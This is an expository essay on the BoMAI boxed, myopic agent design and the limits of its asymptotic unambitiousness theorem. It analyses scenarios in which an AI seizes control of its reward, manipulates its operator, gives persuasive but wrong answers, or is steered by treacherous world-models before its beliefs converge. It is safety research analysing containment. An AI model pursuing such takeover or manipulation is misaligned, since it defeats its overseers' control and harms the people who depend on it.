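# Asymptotic Unambitiousness and an AI Agent's Behavior Before Its Beliefs Converge

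## The BoMAI design and how it chooses its actions

Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, is a theoretical design for an artificial agent that learns from rewards and works inside a sealed room. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proved that, under certain assumptions and with high probability, such an agent will eventually have no incentive to influence anything outside the room. The proof does not establish when this will happen. An agent that becomes safe only after its millionth session could do a good deal of harm before then, so it is important to know how it might behave in the meantime.

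### Why a reward maximizer would seek control of its reward

BoMAI is a reinforcement learning agent, meaning that a designer sends it a numerical reward and it learns which actions bring the most reward. This approach is attractive because it is general. If high reward comes only from finishing the task, an agent that is good enough at collecting reward will finish whatever task the designer sets.

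Reward reaches the agent through a physical process, such as a person pressing a key and a computer recording a number. An agent with enough influence over the world could take over that process, stop people from interfering, and collect the maximum reward for the rest of its existence without doing the task. Cohen and colleagues do not regard this "reward hijacking" as a malfunction, because the agent's directive is only to maximize reward, and hijacking yields the most. They connect it to the instrumental convergence thesis, which Stephen Omohundro put forward in 2008. According to this thesis, an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power because power makes almost any goal easier to reach.

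The argument is clearest for AIXI, Hutter's earlier design for an idealized agent. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) explain it in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, an extended journal version of the BoMAI paper. AIXI considers every hypothesis about the world that a computer program can express. One of these is that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Since this hypothesis is true, it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. From then on, if some course of action would let AIXI seize the keyboard permanently, AIXI will find and take it. Learning more about the world gives AIXI the knowledge it needs for this takeover, so it doesn't solve the problem.

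Careful design would not stop AIXI from exploiting its reward, because no designer can close a loophole that consists of taking over the whole setup. By contrast, the many recorded cases of programs exploiting flaws in their own scoring could each be attributed to a careless designer. The argument about AIXI depends on the agent choosing whatever it expects to bring the most reward. AIXI and BoMAI both do this by construction, so something else in BoMAI's design has to keep the conclusion from applying to BoMAI.

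### The room, the operator and the episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter leave the maximizing alone. They change what the agent can reach before its rewards run out.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each timestep, the agent's action is a text of limited length, which appears on a screen. The operator reads it and enters a reward between 0 and 1 and a text reply, which is the agent's observation. An episode lasts a fixed number of timesteps, m. The operator can leave early by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0 and an empty observation for each remaining timestep. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again. In some episodes, a different person, the mentor, chooses the actions in the agent's place so that the agent can learn from them.

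Cohen and colleagues put a human operator in the room to score the agent's work, because no program can yet judge whether, say, a research proposal is promising. For simpler tasks, an automatic scorer would do. The protection comes from the walls and the rule about the door, not from the operator. The proposed room is a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, then a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage to block electromagnetic signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. The researchers think a nation or a large company could afford to build one.

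Cohen posted a draft online for public criticism before publication. One participant in the discussion under Cohen (2019), *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, called the box's engineering thorough but still would not put a superintelligent agent inside, because the agent might understand physics better than the people who built it. The results about BoMAI assume that the box works.

If it does hold, there is a short intuitive case that the agent has no use for power outside:

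1. BoMAI selects its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and that ends the episode.
3. By then the operator has already given all of the episode's rewards.
4. So no change in the outside world can bring the agent more of the reward it is maximizing.

AIXI would take control of the keyboard to secure later rewards. BoMAI lacks this incentive because it considers only the rewards of the current episode, which is what "myopic" in its name refers to. Its actions can still affect the outside world, because the operator may leave the room and act on what the screen showed. Those effects may even change the rewards of later episodes, but BoMAI does not take those into account when it chooses its actions.

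A participant in the same discussion imagined asking BoMAI whether a set of symptoms calls for emergency treatment. If BoMAI answers "yes", the operator will leave and the remaining rewards will be zero, so it has a reason to answer "no" even when that is wrong. More generally, BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, but to give correct ones only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference.

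### How BoMAI learns about its world

The four steps describe the room as it is, but BoMAI acts on its beliefs about the room, which it has to learn from experience.

Its beliefs consist of weights on world-models. A world-model is a hypothesis in the form of a program: given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action, it assigns a probability to each observation and reward that could come next. BoMAI begins with an infinite list of world-models and gives each one a prior weight greater than zero, so that all the weights add up to one. As observations and rewards come in, it revises the weights by Bayes' rule:

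w(ν | h) = w(ν) · P_ν(h) / Σ w(ν′) · P_ν′(h)

Here ν (nu) is a world-model, h is the history of actions, observations and rewards so far, w(ν) is the model's prior weight, P_ν(h) is the probability the model assigned to that history, and w(ν | h) is its posterior weight. The sum runs over all the world-models on the list and makes the posterior weights add up to one. A model gains weight when it assigned a higher probability to what happened than the other models did on average, and loses weight when it assigned a lower one. The agent's own choices of action are not evidence for or against any model, because their probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

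For example, suppose there are only two models. Model A starts with a weight of 0.75 and assigns a probability of 0.5 to a short answer earning a reward of 1. Model B starts with a weight of 0.25 and assigns a probability of 0.9. After one short answer earns a reward of 1, A's weight falls to 0.625 and B's rises to 0.375. After a second does the same, B overtakes A with a weight of about 0.52.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the list contains a true world-model, μ (mu), whose probabilities exactly match those of the real environment. To make this plausible, they use an enormous list containing every world-model that a certain kind of computing machine can produce. The list therefore includes μ as long as the world follows rules that a computer with access to random numbers could simulate.

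### Planning with the leading world-model

At the start of each episode BoMAI picks out the world-model with the highest posterior weight, the leading world-model, and plans the whole episode with that model alone. What it maximizes is the expected reward for the rest of the episode:

V = expected value of (r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_(m−1))

Here j is the current timestep, counting from zero, r_j is the reward at that timestep, and the expectation uses the leading world-model's probabilities. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every situation that might arise during the episode, and BoMAI looks for the policy with the greatest V. The sum stops at the last timestep of the episode, so it excludes all later rewards.

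A more orthodox Bayesian agent, such as AIXI, would plan with all the models at once, counting each in proportion to its weight. Participants in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* raised a reason not to do this. They worried that some world-models might predict well for a time and then give false predictions to steer the agent. In a weighted average, such models can combine their influence, and Cohen was willing to bet that a group with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total weight could take control. For example, if the models holding 98 percent of the weight rate two answers as equally good, the remaining 2 percent decide between them. If the agent uses only the highest-weighted model, a bad model has to outweigh every other model on its own.

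The drawback is that the leading model alone determines the agent's plan, however narrow its lead. In the example above, model B would do so with 52 percent of the weight, and on an infinite list a model might lead with far less. Another participant doubted that the rule helps much in any case. With so many candidates, some more or less random model will happen to start with slightly more weight than the rest, so following the leader is close to picking a model at random. This concern applies directly to the early episodes, when the evidence has not yet separated the candidates much.

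### Two gaps in the intuitive case

Cohen and colleagues point out two ways in which the four-step argument falls short.

BoMAI does not start with true beliefs. Meddling with the outside world may earn nothing, but the agent will act accordingly only if its leading world-model predicts this. A model that wrongly tied the current episode's reward to events beyond the door would give the agent a motive to bring those events about. Experience should correct such errors in the long run, at least where they concern actions the agent actually takes.

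The other gap is harder to close, because the agent's experience may never reveal it. After the operator gives a reward, the computer stores it in memory, which can later change. Even an agent that predicts everything in the room perfectly could still consider it possible that its "real" reward is whatever value a certain memory cell ends up holding. If so, it could get the maximum reward by tricking the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that eventually overwrites the cell with the highest possible value. An agent that planned this way would again have a reason to seek power outside the room.

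In the intended world-model, reward is the number that the operator enters, whereas in this memory-cell model it is the number stored in memory. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the entered and stored numbers are the same, so the two models assign the same probability to every history that occurs. Bayes' rule then multiplies both of their weights by the same factor at every step. If the memory-cell model started with twice the weight of the intended one, it will still have twice the weight after a billion episodes.

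In the discussion of the draft, a critic objected that this could not go on forever. If the agent ever did act on the memory-cell model, the two models would predict different things, and the false one would lose weight. The agent could therefore make the mistake only a finite number of times, and a theorem about the distant future would still hold. Cohen accepted this argument but wanted a proof of eventual safety whose reasons "don't require dangerous behavior in the interim". That is the right thing to want for anyone concerned with the early period, because the agent's first attempt to seize the computer's memory might succeed.

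### A price on memory

Evidence cannot separate the two models, so the prior has to distinguish them. The 2019 draft penalized world-models for the computing time they used. In the version published in the 2020 AAAI conference proceedings, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter penalized memory space instead.

Each of BoMAI's world-models is a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols in the cells of a tape. These machines have several tapes. One supplies the agent's actions, another supplies random bits, and the machine writes its predicted observations and rewards on a third. The other two are working memory, one with a fixed number of cells, ℓ, and one with infinitely many.

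During an episode, the machine reads actions and writes observations and rewards, using essentially only the ℓ cells of the short tape as working memory. Between episodes, it can use the endless tape without limit, but it cannot write any output.

This division matches the physical setup. Events outside the room cannot reach the operator during an episode, so an accurate model can wait until the episode ends to simulate the outside world. It can then use unlimited memory to compute what the operator did after leaving, how the world responded, and what state the operator was in on returning. During the episode, the model has to track only the room, which has a limited number of possible states.

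The memory-cell model cannot postpone the computation in this way. Before it outputs a reward for the current episode, it has to compute what the cell will hold later, which depends on what happens outside after the door opens. It has to fit this computation on the short tape, along with its simulation of the room.

BoMAI's prior penalizes world-models for using more of that tape. A model that uses ℓ cells has a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1. Each additional cell multiplies the weight by β, so a smaller β means a harsher penalty. If β is one half, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts at a disadvantage of about a million to one. If β is one tenth, the disadvantage is 10^20 to one. The disadvantage never shrinks between models that always make the same predictions.

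A model's starting weight also depends on which Turing machine it uses. The 2019 paper leaves that part of the formula open, but Cohen and colleagues specify it in the journal version. They count a machine's internal states along with its cells, because doubling the number of states adds as much storage as one more cell. Otherwise, a model could store information in its states without penalty. Their measure of space is therefore ℓ + log₂S, where S is the number of states, and the weight falls further as S grows.

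Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter assume, and nothing above proves, that any memory-cell model that is accurate enough needs more space than μ does. Their limit theorem depends on this assumption.

### What "benign" and "unambitious" mean

Proving anything about BoMAI also requires a precise definition of a world-model that gives the agent no reason to meddle. It can't simply be defined as a model whose rewards do not result from outside events caused by the agent's actions, because those rewards are the output of a program, and a program's output is not a real-world event with real-world causes to examine.

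They get around this by asking which real quantity the model's rewards match. This quantity can be any measurable feature of the world with a value between 0 and 1, such as the number the operator last entered. A world-model models that feature if, for every possible sequence of actions, the rewards it predicts have the same probabilities as the feature would have in reality. Maximizing reward according to the model then amounts to maximizing the feature in the real world.

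A world-model is benign if the feature it models does not depend on outside-world events that the current episode's actions caused. The intended model, unlike the memory-cell model, is benign because the number the operator enters during an episode cannot depend on anything the agent has caused beyond the door. An agent is unambitious if it has no incentive to influence the outside world, which is the case whenever it plans with a benign world-model.

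"Benign" and "unambitious" both have narrower meanings than they might seem to. A model can fail to be benign just because it is confused. Cohen and colleagues note that such a model "may not model anything recognizable at all", and an agent that plans with it may be dangerous or just incompetent. An unambitious agent is also not necessarily well-behaved. The draft had called the whole agent "benign". A participant in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* objected that such an agent would still manipulate the operator's mind to get maximum reward if it could, and that the manipulation might have serious effects once the operator went home. Cohen then called the agent "unambitious", one of the critic's suggested terms. In the published papers, "benign" applies only to world-models.

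### A design that nobody can run

BoMAI is a theoretical agent. Its world-models include simulations of the entire world, and to choose its actions it would have to compare a number of possible action sequences that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call it "wildly intractable" but defend it by comparing it to minimax, which chooses a move in a game by examining every possible continuation. Nobody can do that for chess, but the idea had to exist before anyone could build AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The researchers hope that designers of practical agents will one day borrow from BoMAI in the same way. Because nobody can run BoMAI now, any claim about its first thousand episodes has to rest on argument.

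## What the limit theorem proves and what it leaves open

The main safety result about BoMAI concerns the long run. Cohen and colleagues call it the Eventual Benignity Theorem. In symbols:

lim (β → 0) P[ ∃ i₀ ∀ i > i₀ : ν̂(i) is benign ] = 1

Here β is the space penalty and ν̂(i) the leading world-model at the start of episode i. ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". P is the probability of a history in which the real environment supplies the observations and rewards and BoMAI chooses the actions, except in exploratory episodes, when the mentor does. In words, as the designers make the space penalty harsher, the probability approaches 1 that there is some episode i₀ after which every leading world-model is benign.

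### One quantifier at a time

The innermost part, "for every i > i₀", means that a non-benign model never leads after episode i₀. Equivalently, non-benign models lead in only finitely many episodes. Those episodes need not all come at the start. A benign model could lead for the first fifty episodes, lose the lead, and regain it much later. A long run of safe episodes therefore does not show that i₀ has passed.

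The theorem puts "there is an i₀" inside the probability, so i₀ can differ between histories. Two copies of BoMAI in identical rooms could see different things, and one could converge at episode 40 and the other at episode 4 million. For a fixed world and a fixed β, some episode must be late enough for nearly all the histories that converge, but the proof gives no way to calculate it. Neither the agent nor its designers know i₀, and the theorem puts no bound on it.

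The theorem takes the limit over β last, so for any particular β, the probability of convergence may be less than 1. Designers can get the shortfall under 1 percent with a small enough β, but the theorem does not specify how small. It also does not rule out a later i₀ as β shrinks. The harsher penalty lowers the starting weight of the true world-model, μ, relative to cruder models that use less memory, so accurate models may need more evidence to overtake them.

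### Accuracy over the whole future

The proof first shows that the leading world-model eventually becomes ε-accurate on-policy. A world-model is ε-accurate on-policy after episode i if, given the history so far and the way the agent actually chooses its actions, the probability it assigns to any event is within ε of the true probability. The largest difference between these two probabilities, over all events, is the total variation distance between the model and the truth.

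"Any event" includes events that concern the whole infinite future, such as the operator one day giving ten zeros in a row. This makes the requirement much stricter than being nearly right about the next step. Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin at every timestep and reports the result, and a model gives heads a probability of 0.51. The model is off by only 0.01 on each toss, but it assigns probability 0 to the event that heads makes up exactly half of the tosses in the long run. The true probability of that event is 1, so the total variation distance is as large as it can be. Even small errors in an ε-accurate model must therefore fade away or concern things that hardly ever happen.

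Cohen and colleagues chose such a strict definition so that their key assumption would have to hold for fewer models. The definition is lenient in another respect, because it covers only what follows from the actions BoMAI actually takes. The memory-cell model can therefore meet it perfectly as long as nobody tampers with the memory.

The proof that the leading model becomes ε-accurate relies on a theorem from Hutter's *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009). The theorem applies to a learner that always predicts with its highest-weighted model. If the true model is on the learner's list, the total variation distance between the chosen model and the truth goes to zero with probability 1. The list can be infinite, as long as it is countable. The environment does not have to repeat itself or settle into a stable pattern, which matters when it contains a human who learns and changes.

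The proof compares each model with μ by dividing the probability the model gave to the history so far by the probability μ gave to it. If this ratio shrinks toward zero, the model eventually ranks below μ permanently and can no longer be the top-ranked model. If the ratio stays above zero, the model's predictions must merge with those of μ. These two cases are enough for a finite list of models. On an infinite list, there might always be another bad model that does not yet rank below μ. Hutter handles this by combining the models with low starting weights into one weighted average and showing that this average is unlikely to keep overtaking μ.

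The learner may never identify μ, and the leading model can keep changing forever among models whose predictions have become practically the same. But for any ε, there is an episode after which every leading model is ε-accurate on-policy. We can call this episode the accuracy date.

### Why the leading model ends up benign

Cohen and colleagues next show that, with probability approaching 1 as β goes to 0, the leading model eventually uses no more memory than μ. The memory date is the first episode from which this always holds.

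The proof again groups models together, this time combining all those that use more space than μ into a composite whose weight is the sum of theirs. Whenever one of these larger models has the highest weight, it has at least as much weight as μ, and so does the composite. The proof therefore only needs to show that the composite's weight is unlikely to keep catching up with μ's.

One of Hutter's lemmas provides the bound. For any rival to μ and any number c, the probability is at most 1/c that the rival will infinitely often have assigned the history at least c times the probability μ did. If μ starts with more than 100 times the weight of the composite, there is less than a 1 percent chance that larger models will regain the lead infinitely often.

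The space penalty gives μ this head start. How small β must be follows from the form of the prior in the 2020 paper, where a model's weight is proportional to g·β^ℓ. Here ℓ is its number of memory cells and g is a share that depends on which Turing machine it uses, with the shares of all the machines adding up to one. If μ uses L cells, its weight is proportional to g·β^L, while all the models with more cells have a combined weight proportional to β^(L+1)/(1 − β). Dividing one by the other gives:

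head start of μ = g · (1 − β) / β

If the machine that computes μ has a share of one in a million, a head start of 100 to 1 requires a β of about one in a hundred million. A milder penalty might work in practice, but this argument would not prove that it does. The designers do not know which machine computes μ, so they do not know g and cannot tell whether their β is small enough.

Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, strengthens this step. It puts the same limit of 1/c on the chance that the rival *ever* reaches c times the probability that μ assigned. With a small enough β, models that use more space than μ would therefore probably never lead, even in the first episode. Cohen and colleagues state only that this holds eventually.

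The rest of the proof is short:

1. After the accuracy date, every leading model is ε-accurate on-policy.
2. After the memory date, every leading model uses no more space than μ.
3. By assumption, any model that is ε-accurate on-policy and not benign uses more space than μ.
4. So after the later of the two dates, no leading model can be non-benign.

The later date therefore serves as i₀. An accuracy date exists with probability 1, and the assumption is stated as holding with probability 1. The only remaining chance of failure is that no memory date exists, and the designers can make this as unlikely as they like by reducing β.

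If larger models probably never lead, the memory date comes at the start, and i₀ is just the accuracy date. Cohen came to a similar view of an older version of the proof in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, where he also described i₀ as the later of two dates. He considered letting the mentor control the first E episodes. A large enough E would cover the date by which memory-based models had lost the lead, so after those episodes a leading model could be non-benign only if it was also inaccurate. But E could not be made large enough to cover the accuracy date, because raising E delays that date too, presumably because the agent cannot test its own choices until it makes some.

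### The assumption about memory

The third step is the Space Requirements Assumption: if ε is small enough, then with probability 1, at every episode, any world-model that is non-benign and ε-accurate on-policy uses more space than μ. The 2019 draft relied on two other assumptions, which Cohen declared obsolete when he and his coauthors changed the prior.

The space penalty is based on the intuition that simulating the room and part of the outside world during an episode should take more memory than simulating the room alone.

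However, the assumption compares two models held to different standards of accuracy about the room. μ is correct about what would follow from every possible action, whereas its rival only has to be accurate about what follows from the actions BoMAI takes. Suppose BoMAI only ever writes in English. μ must correctly predict how the operator would react to a page of Finnish, but the rival can get this wrong and still be accurate on-policy. If this saves memory, the rival could use the spare cells to simulate events outside the room.

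It might not save much memory. A model that simulates the operator's brain in detail may need no extra memory to work out the reaction to Finnish. A rough summary of the operator's habits would take far less memory than a simulated brain, but it would make repeated small errors, which the strict definition of accuracy rules out. The savings would have to come from parts of the room or the brain that BoMAI's actual behavior never affects. Nobody has shown how large these are.

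Some non-benign models also match no recognizable feature of reality. The assumption requires them to use more space than μ whenever they are ε-accurate, but the intuition behind it does not apply to them, because they need not simulate the outside world.

If the assumption is false, a non-benign model that uses no more space than μ could start with a greater weight than μ. If this model also made the same on-policy predictions as μ, it could keep the greater weight until the agent acted on it, so waiting longer would not solve the problem.

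### Evidence from ten simulated environments

In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on the simpler claim that modeling a larger environment takes more memory. They used OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for testing reinforcement learning agents, and its public leaderboard as it stood on September 3, 2019.

They considered agents that performed above the median and used neural networks. They used the number of units in the network's widest hidden layer as a proxy for memory, and the number of dimensions of the environment's state (how many numbers describe it at a given moment) as a proxy for the environment's size. They left out environments in which the agent sees raw pixels, because the number of dimensions is then a poor guide to size. Several other environments had no qualifying agent, which left ten. For each of these, they picked the qualifying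 agent that used the least memory.

Widths generally rose with the number of dimensions. An agent that drives a car up a hill had a width of 20 for 2 dimensions, while an agent that walks on two legs over difficult ground had a width of 1,600 for 24 dimensions. The agent for Pendulum was an exception, with a width of only 8 for 3 dimensions. Widths also varied between environments with the same number of dimensions. The easier version of the walking task also has 24 dimensions, but its agent had a width of 400.

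In the 2021 journal version, Cohen and colleagues move this material from the appendix into the main text but add no new test. They report the same ten environments, widths and dimensions, taken from the same leaderboard. In both versions they present the results as preliminary evidence, meant mostly to show that researchers can test the assumption empirically, and write that they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter".

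The evidence is far from establishing the claim that the proof requires, partly because it measures the wrong kind of memory. Several of the agents use methods such as DQN and A3C, which train a network to choose actions or estimate their value. Unlike a world-model, such a network does not have to predict what the environment will do next. The width of one layer is also only a rough measure of how much the network can store. Because a programmer chose that width, even the narrowest network on a leaderboard may be much wider than the task requires.

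The comparison between environments is also too loose. Driving a car up a hill is not part of walking on two legs, so the difference in width might reflect how hard the tasks are rather than how much there is to model. Cohen and colleagues suggest a better test, which would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, as the whole world contains the room. They had found no such data. The two walking tasks come closest, since they involve the same walker on easier and harder ground, but one agent for each is very little evidence.

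Even the better test couldn't establish the assumption, which covers every non-benign model on an infinite list, including the most memory-efficient one that any programmer could write. A study of trained networks can show that larger environments usually take more memory, but it can't rule out an exception. That would require a mathematical argument, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that the assumption might follow from other reasonable ones. For now, the theorem is best read as a conditional result. If accurate non-benign models always use more memory than μ, then BoMAI eventually becomes unambitious with high probability.

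### Two learners with the same limit

Even if the assumption is true, the theorem allows very different early histories, as one of Hutter's examples helps show. A learner has two models of a sequence of digits. One predicts ones forever, and the other, which is true, predicts n ones followed by zeros forever. If the learner starts out favoring the false model, it will discover its mistake only after n digits, and n can be any number. Hutter bounds the total error when the learner predicts a fixed number of steps ahead. For predictions about the unlimited future, which ε-accuracy concerns, he shows that no bound can depend only on the true model's position in the list.

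Two hypothetical, simplified versions of BoMAI, Learner A and Learner B, each consider only two world-models: the true one, which is benign, and a false one, which is not benign and starts with more weight. Each learner drops a model as soon as one of its predictions fails. The models' predictions first differ in episode 1 in A's world and in episode 1,000 in B's.

Learner A plans with the false model once, and Learner B does so 1,000 times. From episode 1,001 on, they do not differ. The theorem's conclusion holds for both, with i₀ equal to 1 for A and 1,000 for B. It would still hold for B if the models first disagreed in the billionth episode.

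The false model correctly predicts everything B observes during its first 999 episodes. By the strict definition, however, the model is inaccurate the whole time, because it is wrong about the 1,000th episode. The Space Requirements Assumption therefore does not apply to it, and it may use less memory than μ.

The theorem does not distinguish between mild and severe failures. An episode counts as a lapse if the leading model is non-benign, whether the agent prints nonsense that the operator ignores or persuades the operator to do something disastrous once outside the room. The proof does not limit the harm in a single episode or the total harm over all the episodes before i₀. It also assumes that the computer is never tampered with.

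### Whether anyone could tell that i₀ has passed

Operators have no usable test for whether i₀ has passed, so they cannot rely on waiting for it before trusting BoMAI with anything important. The memory date depends on how much space μ uses, which nobody knows, and the accuracy date depends on predictions about the entire future, which nobody can check in advance.

Inspecting the leading model directly would not be much easier. To show that the model is benign, an inspector would have to find a real-world feature that matches its predicted rewards under every possible sequence of actions. The model is a Turing machine that may contain nothing people would recognize as a description of the world, and Cohen and colleagues treat it as a black box.

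BoMAI's exploration probability, the chance that it hands an episode to the mentor, seems to be one relevant signal. It is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from the mentor, with a maximum of one. If it has fallen almost to zero, the agent expects to learn almost nothing more from the mentor, but this doesn't prove that its leading model is accurate.

Cohen and colleagues do prove a connection between the two. Suppose that the leading model's probability for some possible course of a mentor-led episode is wrong by at least ε. The exploration probability must then be at least:

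min{ 1, ½ · η · z³ · ε · (1 − √(1 − ε))² }

η (eta) is a constant that the designers set, and z is the lowest posterior weight that the truth (μ together with the mentor's actual way of choosing actions) ever has. If η is 1, z is 0.001 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³. Under this bound, the agent could call on the mentor less than once in a trillion episodes while its leading model was still wrong by ten percentage points. The actual exploration probability might be much higher, since the formula gives only a minimum. But using the formula as a test requires knowing z, and therefore knowing which model is true. Cohen and colleagues note that the agent cannot determine how tightly its expected learning limits its prediction error.

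The connection also covers only the model's predictions for episodes that the mentor controls. Even a usable version would not show that the model was accurate about the agent's own plans, or that the model was benign.

### Models that are still inaccurate

Most of what the theorem leaves open about the early period concerns models that are not yet ε-accurate. A harsh space penalty makes it likely that the first leading models use very little memory, but the proof does not restrict what such a small, inaccurate model predicts. The model may be benign, or it may wrongly tie reward to events outside the room.

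In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the critic who had argued that the agent could act on the memory-cell model only a finite number of times also argued that Cohen's intuitive aim was stronger than what the draft's theorem established. Many other things could cause trouble, and the theorem excluded them only because, in the limit, every model that keeps making wrong predictions is rejected. Cohen replied that his proof did more than rely on trial and error, because it showed that the agent's predictions about actions it had never taken would become benign "without ever being tested".

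The space penalty excludes models that use more space than μ, with no need for trial and error. If a smaller model is wrong, the proof relies on its predictions eventually failing, and the agent may plan with the model until they do.

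## The designers' case for early safety and the critics' case against it

The limit theorem does not establish how BoMAI would behave in its early episodes, so the case that they would be safe needs a different argument. BoMAI's designers offered one in a paragraph near the end of their 2020 paper and described it as informal. The main objections came from the public discussion of the draft in 2019, where they were raised by Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and decision theory.

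### Why eventual safety might be no accident

Cohen and colleagues base their case on the theorem that the agent ends up unambitious with probability close to 1. They think this would not happen by accident, and that it suggests "everything is conspiring to make the agent unambitious" throughout its lifetime.

BoMAI's design gives this some support. Its safety features all apply from the first episode, not just after convergence. The room is sealed as tightly in episode 1 as in episode 1,000,000, the agent never counts rewards from later episodes, and the penalty on memory applies before any evidence comes in. Learning should also make the agent safer. AIXI becomes dangerous when it learns that controlling the keyboard brings reward, whereas BoMAI loses its motive to interfere when it learns that nothing outside the room can bring more reward in the current episode. If the safety features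 work from the start and learning adds to their effect, it would be odd for the agent to be dangerous for a long time and then stop.

In a May 2019 note added to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* to announce a revised version of the paper, Cohen wrote that he suspected the agent was unambitious for its entire lifetime, and even benign. He put "asymptotically" in the title because he had proved only that the agent becomes unambitious in the limit. In the abstract of the 2021 journal version, Cohen and colleagues still claim only that the agent eventually learns that interfering with the outside world has no effect on its reward.

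### What the agent learns when the door opens

The designers' more concrete argument is that BoMAI would learn that an open door means no more reward before it knew enough about the outside world to form elaborate plans there. Whenever the operator opens the door early, the agent gets zeros for the rest of the episode. Cohen and colleagues expect it to notice this quickly, and they think people could easily drill the lesson into it during episodes that the mentor controls. The agent would learn about the outside world much more slowly because it never observes that world directly. They argue that its belief about the door is enough to make it unambitious.

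This argument requires only that the agent learn one simple belief before it learns a large and complicated body of knowledge, not that its early beliefs be accurate in general. Bayes' rule makes that plausible. Suppose a world-model gives a 50 percent chance of a zero at each timestep after the door opens, and the operator opens the door with 20 timesteps left. That model assigns a probability of about one in a million to the 20 zeros that follow, while a model that contains the rule assigns them a probability of 1. A single early exit therefore reduces the first model's weight relative to the second by a factor of about a million.

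The prior also helps, because a harsh penalty on memory means the first leading models will be small, and a small model has little room for a detailed simulation of the outside world. Cohen made a similar point about the draft, in which the prior penalized computing time. He expected the agent to start with low-fidelity models of its environment.

But he also expected the agent to far surpass human performance while it was still using these rough models, since people get by with very rough simulations of one another. If a rough model is enough for superhuman performance inside the room, it might also be enough for planning outside it. The agent can also learn about the outside world from the operator's text, without seeing it. In one of the designers' examples, the operator supplies so much data about cancer that BoMAI can predict the effects of treatments. How far the door lesson stays ahead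 of the agent's knowledge of the outside world therefore depends partly on what the operators type. They could hold back such material until they had taught the lesson thoroughly, but the agent would be less useful in the meantime.

A more serious problem is that the zeros show only that no reward has followed an open door so far. The memory-cell model predicts the same zeros as long as nobody overwrites the memory, so more drills would not reduce its weight relative to the intended model. To be unambitious, the agent has to believe that nothing after the door opens can change any of the episode's rewards, including those it has already received. The drills can't establish this, so the designers still need the penalty on memory. The drills can correct a cruder mistake, such as expecting the operator to keep handing out rewards from the corridor.

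Cohen and colleagues call their own argument "hand-waving". They tell unconvinced readers that nobody had proved any other algorithm for general intelligence to be unambitious even in the limit, let alone for its entire lifetime. In discussion of the draft, Alex Turner objected to the related claim that other such algorithms would eventually seek power. Turner had developed attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals, and he argued that such an agent maximizes reward without seeking power. Cohen called the method promising but said he had meant only algorithms with a proof of general intelligence, such as AIXI and a few similar agents. With that qualification, the claim is a good reason to regard BoMAI as progress in research, but it gives no reason to expect the early episodes to be safe.

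### Why a limit result may come cheaply

Christiano argued that BoMAI could act on the memory-cell model only a finite number of times, because the model would tend to lose weight whenever the agent did so. Since the draft's theorem was about the limit, he asked why it needed special machinery for such models.

He also considered that a bad model could avoid being tested by predicting low rewards for good actions, so that the agent never tries them. The mentor's episodes limit this problem because they eventually expose any errors in the model's predictions about what follows from the mentor's actions. A model that predicts those consequences correctly can't make the mentor's way of acting look worse than it is.

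Christiano's argument depends on the sealed room and the one-episode horizon, which make the true world-model harmless, but not on the memory penalty. It also requires the operators and their equipment to survive every lapse. Christiano described this as an implicit assumption that nothing goes irreversibly wrong at any finite time. Given that assumption, he thought this kind of asymptotic safety was easier to get than Cohen had made it sound.

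This criticism concerns the theorem's value rather than its truth. An agent could reach nearly the same limit through a series of real but failed attempts to seize the computer's memory, learning something from each one. People who had to live through those attempts would take little comfort in knowing that they would eventually stop.

Cohen had wanted a proof that avoided this route, and Christiano doubted that the special treatment of memory was enough to provide one. Cohen replied that his proof makes predictions about untried actions benign without testing them. That holds for models that use more memory than the true one, but not for smaller models that are wrong. Even the designers would not want to rely on experience to remove those smaller models if their mistakes could be catastrophic, since they write elsewhere in the 2020 paper that tinkering is not a viable response to existentially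 dangerous failures.

Cohen also defended the agent's safety in the period after the prior has ruled out accurate memory-cell models but before the agent's predictions are accurate. He argued that the agent, like a self-driving car, "has to be confused to be dangerous" during this period. He could not think of a world-model that would plausibly be both dangerous and the agent's leading model at that stage. But he put little weight on this, because it had taken him months to notice the memory-cell model.

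The comparison with a car makes the danger sound like clumsiness, and some early errors might well be no worse. But a model can be "confused" in the theorem's sense just because it will mispredict an episode far in the future, as Learner B's false model was. An agent using such a model could be highly competent until then. A model could also be right about nearly everything, including how to persuade people, and wrong only about where the agent's reward comes from.

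### The demand for a bound

Dai's questions came from a worry about treacherous world-models, which predict well until a chosen moment and then predict falsely to steer the agent. In the 2019 discussion, Christiano told Dai that the theorem allowed these models to cause trouble any finite number of times, as long as the operators got through enough episodes without a disaster. The danger is still disputed. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue against a version that Christiano put forward in 2016, as it applies to systems trained to imitate people.

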